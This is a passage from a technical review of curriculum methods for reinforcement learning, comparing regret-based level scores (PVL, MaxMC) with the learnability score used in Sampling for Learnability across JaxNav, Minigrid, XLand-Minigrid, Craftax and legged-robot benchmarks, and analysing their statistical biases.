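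PVL is also noisy after one attempt. With an accurate critic, its expected value on the rarely solved maze is 0.09, but one attempt in ten gives 0.9 and the rest give 0. Because PLR updates a level's score after each visit and favours the top ranks, the maze can jump to the top after a lucky success and drop to the bottom after the next failure. Learnability therefore describes PVL's long-run average better than it describes the ranking at any one moment. MaxMC does not drop like this after a failure, because it keeps the highest return achieved on the level.

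A permanent record of the highest return is useful in a maze where the same moves always have the same result. Even a lucky success there proves that a solution exists, so R_max can never exceed the best possible return. When chance decides the outcome, R_max can exceed the best expected return. On the coin-toss level from the PAIRED example, MaxMC with an accurate critic is 0.5 after the first win and PVL averages 0.25, although true regret is 0. More training will not lower either score.

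In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) calls the misestimation of regret a fundamental challenge for environment design. He warns that both scores can overemphasise tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness and overlook challenges it would learn from. The coin-toss level is an example of the first problem, and the solvable maze that scores −0.8 is an example of the second.

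Opponents can also make old scores unreliable. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended regret-based replay to two-player games such as laser tag. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues argue that regret estimates become inaccurate if the student plays against copies of itself, because the opponent keeps changing. For instance, the highest return a student got against a weak early opponent may be out of reach against a later one. Their method keeps frozen copies of past opponents and gives each its own buffer of levels, so that each estimate refers to a fixed opponent.

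### Which simplifications matter in practice

The simple maze leaves out several features of real training, and setting λ to 1 is the simplification that matters most for PVL. Jiang and colleagues used 0.95 in mazes and 0.9 in racing. When λ is below 1, a surprise at the goal counts for less at steps far from it. This affects PVL because PVL averages over all the steps.

If the critic still predicts 0.8 in every state and there is still no discount, but λ is 0.95 instead of 1, a success after 20 steps has a PVL of about 0.13 and a success after 100 steps has a PVL of about 0.04. With λ = 1, both would be 0.2. Lowering λ therefore adds a second bias towards easy mazes, because their routes tend to be short. These figures would change if the critic's predictions rose as the agent approached the goal, since some of the prediction error would then occur earlier.

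In these mazes, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 − T/250, where T is the number of steps taken, so a student could have regret even on a maze that it always solved. Suppose the best route takes 25 steps and the student always takes 100. The best reward is 0.9, the student's is 0.6, and the true regret is 0.3. If the critic has learned to predict 0.6 and the student has never found a faster route, both PVL and MaxMC are zero, ignoring the discount. The same can happen with a slow but consistent driver on a racetrack. With an accurate critic, PVL measures how much the student's returns vary and MaxMC measures how far its best attempt is above its average, so neither detects possible improvements that the student has never achieved.

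A real critic's prediction also changes during an attempt, even when it is accurate. Suppose an agent solves a maze half the time, and the maze has one fork midway, after which the outcome is certain. The prediction is 0.5 before the fork and 1 or 0 after it. The return of a successful attempt exceeds the prediction only in the first half, so expected PVL (with λ back at 1) is 0.125 instead of 0.25. If the fork came right at the end, expected PVL would be close to 0.25. Two mazes with the same success rate can therefore have quite different PVL scores, depending on when the outcome becomes clear. MaxMC still averages 0.5 if successes and failures last equally long, and more if failures last longer.

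Discounting has a smaller effect. Jiang and colleagues used a discount of 0.5% per step in mazes, which makes an accurate prediction rise as the student nears the goal while R_max stays fixed. On a mastered maze with a 50-step route, this moves MaxMC above zero by about a tenth of the reward if the program records R_max without a discount, or below zero by about the same amount if it applies one. That could reorder mazes with similar scores, but with an accurate critic, MaxMC would still distinguish a mastered maze from a half-solved one.

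## The 2024 robot-navigation study: do the scores find what the agent can still learn?

How well PVL and MaxMC pick levels in practice depends on how accurate the critic is. In 2024, Rutherford and colleagues examined this by scoring thousands of levels with a trained student and its critic. They had built a robot simulator, JaxNav, and PLR and ACCEL had failed to beat domain randomisation in its four-robot version. They looked for the reason in the simpler one-robot version.

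### JaxNav

JaxNav places a square robot, half a metre wide, on an 11-by-11-metre map where walls can fill up to 60% of the one-metre cells. The robot must reach a goal without hitting anything. It senses its surroundings with lidar, a set of laser distance readings that reach at most 6 metres and stop at the first wall. It also receives its speed and the direction of the goal. It sets its forward and turning speeds ten times a second. Because its acceleration is limited, it needs about a second to stop from full speed. The gaps between the robot and the walls are similar to those in the BARN Challenge, an annual contest in which robots navigate tight spaces by lidar.

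The robot gains 4 points for reaching the goal and loses 4 for a collision. It also gains a little for moving closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, and loses 0.01 for every step.

These conditions make prediction hard for the critic. Lidar can't detect what is around a corner, so a clear route and a dead end can produce the same readings. The critic must also predict how well the student drives. In a grid maze, a student that knows the route will almost certainly reach the goal, but in JaxNav a small steering error at a corner can turn a gain of 4 into a loss of 4. Rutherford and colleagues found that the most learnable levels tended to involve a lot of turning and intricate obstacle avoidance, but not especially long routes.

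### Scoring 2,500 levels

The researchers took the student from their best PLR run with MaxMC and had it attempt random levels. From these they assembled 2,500 levels, with 250 in each of ten equal bands of success rate from 0 to 1. The student then played every level again, for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and the researchers averaged the results. This made the scores less subject to luck than they are in training, where a level's score can depend on one or two lucky attempts.

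The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with the student's success rate and average return. This correlation is 1 if two quantities rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship.

| Score | Correlation with success rate | Correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMC | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| PVL | 0.51 | 0.42 |
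| PLR's original score (average absolute error) | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Rutherford and colleagues concluded that MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a "slight" one with success rate. They found a weak correlation between PVL and learnability, but PVL varied so much that mastered levels often scored as high as learnable ones. The correlation between MaxMC and success rate was 0.61, which is stronger than "slight" suggests. Success rate accounts for about 37% of the variation in MaxMC and 26% of the variation in PVL.

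The paper reports the scores' correlations with success rate but not with learnability, and the former can't replace the latter. Learnability is symmetrical around a success rate of 0.5, so its correlation with success rate is exactly zero when success rates are evenly spread. The 0.07 correlation for PLR's original score could therefore mean that the score peaks on levels the agent solves half the time, as its designers intended, or that it is mostly noise. Similarly, a score that correlates with success rate at 0.61 could still correlate with learnability at up to 0.79. The evidence that MaxMC doesn't track learnability comes from the scatter plot.

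An overall correlation is also a poor guide to the top of the ranking, which matters most for training. When PLR chose levels by score in JaxNav, it drew from the 32 highest-scoring levels in a buffer of 1,000. A score could rank levels poorly overall and still put good ones at the top.

### What the buffers contained

Rutherford and colleagues therefore also checked which levels the methods had stored. At regular points in training, they measured the student's success rate on each level in the buffer and that level's learnability, then averaged the results over training and three runs. SFL, their own method, tests many random levels and keeps the most learnable, so its records also include data on random levels.

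| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random levels tested by SFL | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The highest possible learnability is 0.25. The levels that PLR and ACCEL stored were about as learnable as random ones. The result was no better for the 50 highest-scoring levels in each buffer, and neither score had a statistically significant correlation with learnability within the buffers.

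The high success rates are harder to interpret. The random levels had a mean success rate of 0.69, a median of 0.99 and very low learnability, so the student must have solved most of them nearly always and the rest almost never. Many of the unsolved levels were probably impossible, because by the end of training every method's students solved more than 95% of random levels known to be solvable. If 69 of 100 random levels were mastered and 31 were never solved, discarding 19 of the unsolved ones would raise the mean success rate to 0.85, the figure for PLR with PVL. This would not require any preference for easy levels over hard solvable ones, and a perfect regret score would also discard impossible levels.

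PLR kept some unsolvable levels. Rutherford and colleagues report that SFL's levels were considerably more likely to be solvable than PLR's, although both sets had similar wall counts and route lengths.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Each method trained its own student, so the success rates in different rows describe different students. SFL rebuilds its selection every 50 updates, whereas PLR can keep a level for much longer, so some of the mastered levels in PLR's buffer may have been learnable when PLR stored them. Old scores can't explain the correlations from the 2,500 levels, however, because the researchers computed new scores for those levels.

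### Fewer rules in XLand-Minigrid

The researchers also studied level selection in XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks. Each task has a *ruleset*, which combines a goal with rules for what happens when the student interacts with objects. The student plays in a 13-by-13 grid divided into four rooms, and the curriculum chooses from a library of three million rulesets. The paper uses the average number of rules as a rough measure of difficulty.

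PLR began by choosing rulesets with about as many rules as random sampling did, then drifted towards rulesets with fewer rules as training went on. SFL chose rulesets with well below the average number of rules from the start, and its students performed better. PLR's drift looks like the preference for easy tasks seen in JaxNav, but if fewer rules mean easier tasks, it moved PLR towards the more successful curriculum.

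Easier tasks may have been the right choice for these students, which won little more than a quarter of their test attempts under any method. When a student fails most tasks, the ones it can sometimes solve will be among the easier ones. The differences between methods were also small, since all the averages fell between about five and six rules. The rule counts show that the methods chose different tasks, but we would need the student's success rate on those tasks to tell whether PLR chose badly.

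### From success rate to true regret

The abstract of the conference version makes the stronger claim that practical estimates of regret "do not correlate with regret but with success rate", although the study did not measure true regret on the 2,500 levels. The abstract of another version by Rutherford and colleagues claims only that the scores do not predict learnability, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites the study for that narrower finding.

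The stronger claim can still be partly tested with the published numbers. If only reaching the goal counts and every level can be solved with certainty, true regret is exactly 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. Each score's correlation with regret is then the negative of its correlation with success rate, which is −0.61 for MaxMC and −0.51 for PVL. Both scores would therefore tend to be lower on levels with more regret.

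Impossible levels complicate this, because their regret is 0 while 1 − p is 1. The 2,500 levels probably included some, all in the lowest band of success rates. Even if every level in that band was impossible, regret would still correlate with success rate at about −0.46. MaxMC's correlation with regret could then be at most 0.42. So if only success counts, MaxMC was at best a mediocre guide to regret on these levels.

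The stored levels allow a second check, which works even if some of them are impossible. A level's regret is at most 1 − p, so a buffer's average regret is at most one minus its average success rate. That limit is about 0.16 for PLR and 0.06 for ACCEL. Nearly all the levels SFL selected must have been solvable, because a level's measured learnability is zero unless the student has solved it at least once. Their average regret was therefore about 0.41, more than twice that of the levels stored by PLR or ACCEL, which are both designed to find high-regret levels.

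These calculations ignore JaxNav's other rewards. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* defines learnability only for tasks where the return is 0 or 1, and 1 − p equals regret only under much the same condition. Suppose a robot always reaches the goal but spends 50 steps too close to a wall. Ignoring the discount, it loses 5 points, which is more than the goal is worth. If it could have taken a wider route of the same length, its regret is 5 even though 1 − p is 0.

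The best possible return also varies between levels. In JaxNav, a robot that starts ten metres from the goal can earn about 2.5 points for moving closer, while one that starts two metres away can earn only about 0.5. These differences are smaller than the 8-point gap between reaching the goal and crashing, and Rutherford and colleagues report that return and success rate were strongly correlated. So 1 − p probably approximates regret fairly well on most solvable JaxNav levels, but they did not test this.

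A direct test would be easier in a grid maze, with an exact solver like the one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Even in JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues could have recomputed their correlations using only solvable levels, since they already screened levels for solvability when testing their students.

### How far the correlations generalise

All the correlations come from one trained student in one simulator. That student had trained on levels chosen by MaxMC, so its critic may have made different errors from the critic of a student trained on random levels. The buffer results cover two methods, both scores and three runs, but they also come only from single-robot JaxNav.

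The evenly spread sample is also very different from the levels a curriculum encounters. A level with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9 has a learnability of at least 0.09. Random levels averaged only about 0.01, so at most about one in six could have had a success rate in that range, compared with eight in ten in the sample. Even spacing is useful for seeing how a score behaves across the full range of success rates. But when PLR samples random levels, it mostly has to separate mastered levels from impossible ones and find the few in between. The correlations could be quite different on that mix.

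### Is the critic to blame?

Rutherford and colleagues hypothesize that the root cause is poor value estimation. In their account, the student sees so little of the map that its critic can't predict returns well, which makes both scores noisy. They did not report the critic's accuracy, although they could have measured it by comparing the critic's predictions with the returns on the same 2,500 levels.

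The PVL result is consistent with this explanation. In a simple maze with one reward at the end and evenly spread success rates, the correlation between average PVL and success rate would be 0 if the critic were accurate and 1 if it always predicted the same value. The measured correlation, 0.51, falls between the two.

Mead and colleagues put more of the blame on the formulas, which give high scores only where the student achieves high returns. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also criticises PVL's formula. It splits the regret from a single action into three parts: the error in the estimated value, the immediate reward lost by not choosing the best action, and the later reward lost as a result. It argues that PVL captures only the value error and is therefore an inadequate stand-in for regret. This argument is algebraic and includes no comparison of PVL with true regret.

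A better critic would not fix the effect of discounting on MaxMC. If the highest return is undiscounted, as Cho and colleagues describe it, this effect is larger in JaxNav than in the mazes. The discount in JaxNav is 1% per step. Suppose the student always drives ten metres straight to the goal at full speed, which takes 100 steps. Counting only the 4 points for the goal, an accurate critic's predictions average about 2.5 over the drive, so MaxMC is about 1.5 even though regret is zero. That error is large, since MaxMC scores in the study ranged only from roughly −0.5 to 3. But a level with the same route that the student solved half the time would score higher, so discounting alone doesn't explain why MaxMC rose with success rate.

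High PVL went with high success rates in JaxNav, but it doesn't always go with easy levels. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained students with PLR and PVL in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics tasks from shapes, joints and thrusters. In the largest of three task sizes, PVL stayed high although the student rarely solved the levels and their learnability was low. These results are averages for each task size, so PVL could still have favoured the easier levels within each size.

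The critic also got worse at ranking outcomes in Kinetix, most of all on the largest tasks, which fits the idea that poor value estimates accompany poor level choices. To make training more stable, Obando-Ceron and colleagues then limited the size of the network's weights and had the critic predict a distribution over ranges of values instead of a single number. The critic's rankings improved and PVL fell at all three task sizes. But the learnability of the chosen levels stayed about the same on small tasks, rose on medium ones and fell late in training on large ones.

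The experiment can't rule out that poor value estimation is the whole problem. If it were, better value estimates should have led PLR to more learnable levels at every size, but the changes also made the students more capable, which alters how learnable a given level is.

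## Sampling for Learnability: the replacement score and its own errors

If the critic makes PVL and MaxMC unreliable, one remedy is to rank levels without it. Rutherford and colleagues did this in Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which counts how often the student succeeds on each of thousands of random levels. The critic's errors no longer affect the ranking, but success counts also have errors.

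### How SFL chooses levels

In single-robot JaxNav, SFL repeats four steps:

1. It generates 5,000 random levels.
2. The current student plays each level for 2,000 time steps without learning from any of them.
3. SFL computes the success rate p on each level and keeps the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
4. The student trains for 50 updates on levels drawn at random from those 100. SFL then replaces all 100.

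Each update runs 256 copies of the simulator in parallel for 512 steps, so each stored level gets about 128 turns before SFL replaces it. The settings differ between domains. In Minigrid, a standard grid-maze environment, SFL tests 25,000 levels, keeps 1,000 and replaces them every 100 updates. Half of the training levels are new random ones.

One round of testing in JaxNav uses 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. SFL is still practical because the simulators run on graphics processors, which can play thousands of levels at once, and because the test steps require no learning calculations. Rutherford and colleagues timed one cycle in Minigrid at 2.2 seconds for testing and 35 seconds for training. With a slow simulator, testing could take longer than training.

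### Where the formula comes from

The progress formula that Tzannetos and colleagues proved for one-step tasks follows from how their learner changes. In each task, one action succeeds with probability p* and the other never succeeds. If the learner picks the first action with probability q, its success rate is p = qp*.

This learner changes only after a success. Each change is proportional to 1 − q, because a learner that nearly always picks the good action has little left to adjust. The expected progress from one attempt is therefore proportional to the chance of a change times its size:

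p × (1 − q) = p(1 − p/p*)

The proof measures progress by the distance between the learner's current settings and ideal ones, and it covers only the next update. It also assumes that the learner learns nothing from failures.

A second proof relaxes the assumption about failures. It describes an abstract learner that closes a fraction α of the gap to its best success rate after a success, and a smaller fraction β after a failure. Its expected progress is:

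(p* − p) × (αp + β(1 − p))

If β is 0, this is proportional to p(p* − p), which is learnability when p* is 1. As β approaches α, it approaches α(p* − p), which is proportional to regret. For solvable levels, which score to use depends on how much the student learns from failing. If the student learns a quarter as much from a failure as from a success, the best level is one it solves a third of the time. If it learns at least half as much, the best level is one it has never solved.

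Both proofs also assume that practice on one task doesn't affect performance on any other. This is harder to defend, since a curriculum is supposed to teach skills that carry over to other levels. A maze that teaches a widely useful skill gets the same learnability score as a maze that teaches a rarely useful one, if their success rates are equal. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a term for how similar a practice task is to the tasks the agent must eventually perform. This requires knowing those tasks in advance, and in UED they are normally unknown.

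### Testing students on their worst levels

Researchers had usually compared UED methods on a handful of hand-made levels. Rutherford and colleagues objected that such levels are arbitrary and say little about whether a student is robust. Their alternative is based on *conditional value at risk*, a measure of how bad the worst cases are:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, keeping only solvable ones.
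2. Have the trained student attempt each level ten times.
3. Find the α% of levels where it did worst.
4. Test it again on those levels, and report its average success rate in the new attempts.

Without the second test, the result would be too low, because some levels look bad only through bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026), which compares curricula for simulated four-legged robots, gives an example. A student with a 50% chance of solving each of 2,000 levels attempts each level four times. On the quarter of levels where it does worst, its measured success rate is only 19%, but new attempts at those same levels would average 50%.

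The second test leaves a smaller error in the other direction. Ten attempts are too few to identify the worst levels exactly, so the chosen set is usually a little easier than the true worst set.

### Results in four domains

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL.

| Domain | Runs per method | Training budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | 10 | Same computing time as ACCEL | SFL best on worst-case levels over a wide range of α |
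| JaxNav, four robots | 5 | Same number of updates | SFL best on both random and hand-made maps |
| Minigrid | 10 | Same number of updates | SFL best on worst-case levels; most methods similar on hand-made mazes |
| XLand-Minigrid | 5 | Same computing time as PLR | SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation on worst-case and average results |

ACCEL is missing from XLand-Minigrid because the tasks there come from a fixed library and cannot be edited.

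In JaxNav and Minigrid, students trained with every method solved the vast majority of solvable random levels, and SFL's average success rate was only slightly higher. Its advantage was therefore mostly on a small share of hard levels. Those levels matter for a robot that must not crash, but the average alone gives little reason to switch to SFL. In Minigrid, the advantage also disappeared when mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60.

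The comparison was fair in most respects. A full single-robot run took about 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with PLR or ACCEL, so SFL's training was shortened to compensate. Robust PLR took 84 minutes. SFL also had fewer tuning runs (60) than PLR (90) or ACCEL (270). But the four-robot comparison gave SFL an advantage, because matching the number of updates let it use more computing time. On the same type of graphics card, an SFL run took about 25 hours and an ACCEL run about 18.

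SFL's run time can be much higher in other environments. In XLand-Minigrid, the experiments in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* took over nine hours per SFL run and less than three per PLR run.

### Is the score responsible?

SFL differs from PLR in both its score and its procedure, so its success alone doesn't show that PLR's score was at fault. Rutherford and colleagues ran several tests to separate the effects of the two.

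The oracle method "Perfect Regret" keeps SFL's procedure but samples only solvable levels and ranks them by 1 − p, which is close to true regret on such levels. In single-robot JaxNav, it was the only method to match SFL on both the worst-case levels and the hand-made maps. This suggests that regret is a good target there if a curriculum can measure it.

The oracle depends on information about which levels are solvable. When unsolvable levels were also allowed, it performed poorly because it prioritised them, as the worst-case rule does.

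The oracle's success also raises a question about the case for learnability, because the highest values of 1 − p belong to solvable levels that the student almost never solves, and the simple theory predicts that these levels teach little. The oracle may succeed because JaxNav rewards the robot for approaching the goal and penalises it for collisions, so it can learn from failed attempts. In the abstract learner above, this would correspond to a larger β, which moves the best level towards lower success rates.

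The second set of tests swapped the scores between methods in both JaxNav and Minigrid. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used PVL instead of learnability. This is good evidence that the score matters. SFL with learnability still beat every other combination, so its procedure seems to help as well. SFL measures each level over 2,000 steps in JaxNav, while PLR scores a new level on the 512 steps of a single update.

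*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues) reports a contrary result. In Minigrid, where true regret could be computed, PLR did no better with it than with MaxMC. If MaxMC's errors were all that held PLR back, true regret should have helped. The paper mentions this only in a footnote, without figures, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a better score may not be enough without a better way of using it.

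### Does the exact formula matter?

Rutherford and colleagues also tried other scores that, like learnability, are zero when the student always or never succeeds at a level, but that rank the levels in between differently.

| Score for levels solved sometimes | JaxNav | XLand-Minigrid |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the same for all | Worse than learnability, better than PLR and ACCEL | Worse than learnability, better than PLR |
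| Highest at low success rates | About as good as learnability | Poor |
| Highest at high success rates | Much worse than learnability | Closest to learnability |

The uniform score uses only whether the student has both solved and failed a level, yet it beat the established methods in both domains. Much of SFL's advantage over them may therefore come from discarding levels the student always or never solves. The learnability formula adds a further gain.

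In JaxNav, moving the peak of the score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best results. Performance fell slightly as the peak moved higher, and a peak at 0.99 did poorly. A success rate of 0.5 is a reasonable target, but these experiments don't show that it is the exact optimum.

The best alternative differed between the two domains, perhaps because the students' success rates differed. In JaxNav they solved most levels, so the rare failures were worth practising. In XLand-Minigrid they failed most of their test attempts, and a score that favoured harder tasks may have given them too few successes to learn from. Learnability did well in both, which supports the authors' view that it is more robust.

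### A mixed result on four-legged robots

Gilewicz and colleagues tested the score independently by training five kinds of simulated four-legged robot to walk over slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks, with five runs per method. Their "SFL" is Robust PLR with learnability in place of PVL. It is a good test of the score, but a poor one of SFL because it lacks SFL's rebuilt buffer. They also ran a version of ACCEL with each score.

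The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when learnability replaced PVL. The random levels are at a quarter of full difficulty, and the held-out terrain consists of structured courses that no method trained on.

| Robot | PLR, random levels | PLR, held-out terrain | ACCEL, random levels | ACCEL, held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | −0.6 | +0.8 | −7.4 | −4.2 |
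| Go1 | −0.8 | +2.2 | +7.6 | −0.8 |
| Go2 | −1.7 | +0.7 | −5.7 | −3.0 |
| Barkour | −2.4 | +8.2 | +8.8 | −4.4 |
| Spot | +2.7 | +5.2 | +0.7 | +0.9 |

On held-out terrain, learnability helped all five robots in PLR, but only Barkour and Spot had gains that were large compared with the variation between runs. In ACCEL, it hurt four of the five. The advantage seen in JaxNav and Minigrid does not carry over consistently to these robots.

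One likely reason is that PVL had a better critic. In this benchmark, the critic receives a scan of the terrain ahead of the robot, which Gilewicz and colleagues included so that value-based scores could distinguish between terrains. In JaxNav, the critic receives only the student's observations. If poor value estimates are the main problem with PVL, replacing it should help less when the critic has more information.

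Cho and colleagues' method, TRACED, does not test levels for learnability, but on four-robot JaxNav it performed about as well as SFL and better than Robust PLR.

### Lucky levels

Learnability is simple to define, but a curriculum has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If the student succeeds k times in n attempts, the estimated success rate is k/n and the estimated learnability is (k/n)(1 − k/n). On average, this is too low by a fixed factor:

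average estimate = ((n − 1)/n) × p(1 − p)

With four attempts, the average estimate is three quarters of the true value. With one attempt, the estimate is always zero because the measured success rate k/n is either 0 or 1. The estimate is low on average because random variation in k/n raises the average of (k/n)² by p(1 − p)/n.

This bias is harmless if every level gets the same number of attempts, since it lowers all the scores in the same proportion. In JaxNav, though, SFL gives each level the same number of steps. A ten-metre drive takes at least 100 steps, so 2,000 steps allow about 20 such drives, and more if the robot crashes early. The estimated learnability of a level averages 95% of the true value with 20 attempts, but 75% with four long ones. SFL therefore slightly favours levels with short attempts.

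Selection causes a larger error. Suppose the student attempts each level four times, and a level looks ideal if the student succeeds exactly twice. This happens 4.9% of the time on a level with a true success rate of 0.1. The estimated learnability is then 0.25, although the true value is 0.09.

A curriculum may test many such levels, so this can happen often even if it is rare for any one level. Suppose the candidates include 1,000 levels with a success rate of 0.1 and 100 with a rate of 0.5. The table shows how many of each would, on average, look ideal or nearly ideal.

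| Attempts per level | Result that counts as ideal | Of the 1,000 levels with p = 0.1 | Of the 100 levels with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 successes | 49 | 38 |
| 20 | 8 to 12 successes | fewer than 1 | 74 |

With four attempts per level, more than half of the levels that look ideal are ones the student seldom solves. The levels that look ideal have an estimated learnability of 0.25, but their true average is about 0.16. Although estimates are too low on average across all levels, they are too high among the selected ones, because levels whose estimates are too high by chance are more likely to be selected. With 20 attempts, the problem almost disappears.

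The JaxNav settings probably give each level enough attempts to avoid the worst of this, although Rutherford and colleagues don't report the number. The average learnability of 0.22 in SFL's buffer could be somewhat inflated if it was calculated from the same attempts used to select the levels.

Re-testing would reduce the error in training, as it does in the worst-case evaluation. SFL could shortlist 200 levels, test them again and keep the best 100, which would add only 4% to the test steps in JaxNav. Tzannetos and colleagues considered it brittle to always pick the top-scoring task, so they drew tasks at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with the score. Their critic-based version still worked well when they added noise of up to 0.2 to the critic's values.

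SFL's errors are at least short-lived. It discards the whole buffer after 50 updates, so a level that got in by luck would have to get in by luck again to stay.

### Levels decided by chance

More attempts do not correct the score when the outcome depends on luck. The coin-toss level from the PAIRED example has a learnability of 0.25, the highest possible, although there is nothing to learn.

The error comes from assuming that the best achievable success rate, p*, is 1. Tzannetos and colleagues' formula gives the right answer if p* is known. When p and p* are both 0.5, expected progress is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5/0.5) = 0. They suggested estimating p* from the student's best attempts, but that wouldn't help with a coin toss, because the best attempts are all wins and the estimate would be 1 again.

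Rutherford and colleagues restrict SFL to deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same result, but other researchers have used the score more widely. The four-legged robots receive random speed and turning commands, and they succeed if they end up far enough from the start without falling. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate that a Spot robot that followed its test commands perfectly would get far enough only 62% of the time, and a Go1 or Go2 only 70%, because turning shortens the distance. These rates correspond to learnabilities of 0.24 and 0.21, so flat ground could score close to the maximum even for a robot that already walks perfectly. The training commands were different and included slower ones, so the exact figures would differ, but this effect may be one reason for the mixed results.

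*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, which uses learnability to choose levels in a survival game, also warns that a curriculum will keep oversampling a level whose success rate stays near 0.5 because the outcome is random. It suggests also measuring learning progress, the change in success rate over time, which would average zero for such a level. But progress is harder to measure because it is the difference between two noisy estimates.

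### Levels the student has never solved

If a level's true success rate is 0.02, the student will fail all of 20 attempts about two thirds of the time. SFL will then give the level a score of zero, the same score it gives an impossible level.

SFL excludes impossible levels without a solver, but it also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the student. This matters little if random sampling also produces many levels of intermediate difficulty, since the student can learn from those first and solve the harder ones later. It matters more when a necessary skill appears only in levels the student never solves, as might happen in the mazes with keys and locked doors that Mead and colleagues studied. If every candidate scores zero, SFL has no basis for choosing between them.

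SFL also depends on the random generator to produce useful levels. Rutherford and colleagues note that this may become infeasible in very large spaces of levels, where random sampling might rarely produce even a valid one.

### Rewards that are not all or nothing

Learnability needs a clear definition of success, and many tasks don't have one. In Craftax, for example, a survival game with crafting, exploration and combat, an agent collects rewards for dozens of separate achievements. Monette and colleagues extended the score to such tasks, starting from the fact that p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The obvious generalisation is to rank levels by how much the student's return varies between attempts.

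This did not work well enough on its own. In several domains, levels where the agents did very poorly also had a high variance in return, so variance alone did not pick out levels of intermediate difficulty. To correct this, the authors multiply two quantities:

generalised learnability = (standard deviation of returns on the level) × (bell curve evaluated at the level's average return)

The bell curve is centred on the average return across all levels in the buffer, and its width depends on how much the levels' averages differ. A level whose average return is two standard deviations from the centre gets about 14% of the score of a level at the centre with equally variable returns.

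With the correction, "intermediate" now means close to the average for the current buffer, which might consist mostly of easy levels. Even when the only outcomes are wins and losses, the formula does not reduce to p(1 − p). If the levels' success rates have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is highest at a success rate of about 0.75.

Monette and colleagues checked the new score on 5,000 random Minigrid levels and found that it was highest at intermediate success rates. However, success is already well defined in Minigrid, so ordinary learnability would work there. They acknowledge that the score could favour levels with a wide range of possible rewards, although they did not find this to be a problem in practice. The score also counts variation caused by chance, as ordinary learnability does.

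In Craftax, SFL with generalised learnability beat PLR with MaxMC, the best earlier UED method in that environment. NCC, which uses the same score as SFL, also beat it. NCC learns how often to train on each level, raising the probability of high-scoring levels while a second term keeps the choice varied. SFL and NCC performed about equally well, which suggests that the score accounted for most of the gain.

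### What the convergence proof covers

Earlier UED guarantees applied only if training reached an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues proved that an idealised version of NCC approaches a local equilibrium, where small changes to the student's network can no longer improve the student much, given that the choice of levels adapts to it. This is weaker than reaching the best possible minimax-regret policy.

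The proof requires the student and the level selector to have exactly opposite interests. Regret meets this condition because the best possible return on a level is fixed, so any increase in the student's return lowers regret by the same amount. Learnability does not meet it, because when the student's success rate on a level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the student's return and the level's score both rise, so both sides gain.

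NCC therefore has no guarantee when it scores levels by learnability, even though learnability gave it its best results in XLand-Minigrid and Craftax. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC beat earlier methods by a wide margin with learnability but not with PVL. In Minigrid, where true regret can be computed, NCC with regret was clearly the best method on worst-case levels. The practical version of NCC also departs from the proof in other ways, such as replacing levels in the buffer during training.

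These results fit the oracle experiment in JaxNav. True regret does well when a curriculum can measure it and has a suitable way to use it. In many of the domains where a curriculum can't measure true regret, learnability does better than the usual estimates of it.

### Adoption in 2026

By 2026, learnability had become a standard choice. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates practice problems for AI systems that design learning algorithms, builds its environment-design tasks on SFL's code. The paper describes regret as theoretically principled and learnability as "more empirically motivated".

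*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) calls SFL the best-performing method on Kinetix, the physics simulator. Students trained there with SFL kept improving for much longer when the researchers ran more simulations in parallel. Obando-Ceron and colleagues' changes to stabilise training also improved results averaged over PLR, ACCEL and SFL. In both cases, the researchers improved the students without changing the rule for choosing levels, so a better score addresses only part of what holds these students back.

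*Dreaming in Code* applies learnability to levels that a language model writes as programs. Its system picks an existing level as a parent, prompts the model to write a new version suited to the student's current ability, and tests the result in Craftax. It uses learnability to choose parents and stored levels to replay.

In Craftax, success rates did not at first reliably measure the student's ability. The game gives many easy rewards, for instance for eating and collecting resources, and the student tended to pursue those instead of the goal of a generated level. Its success rate was then low even on levels it could have solved, and the curriculum could not distinguish hard levels from those whose goal the student had ignored. To correct this, a bonus was added for completing the goal, set to at least twice the student's recent average return in the normal game.

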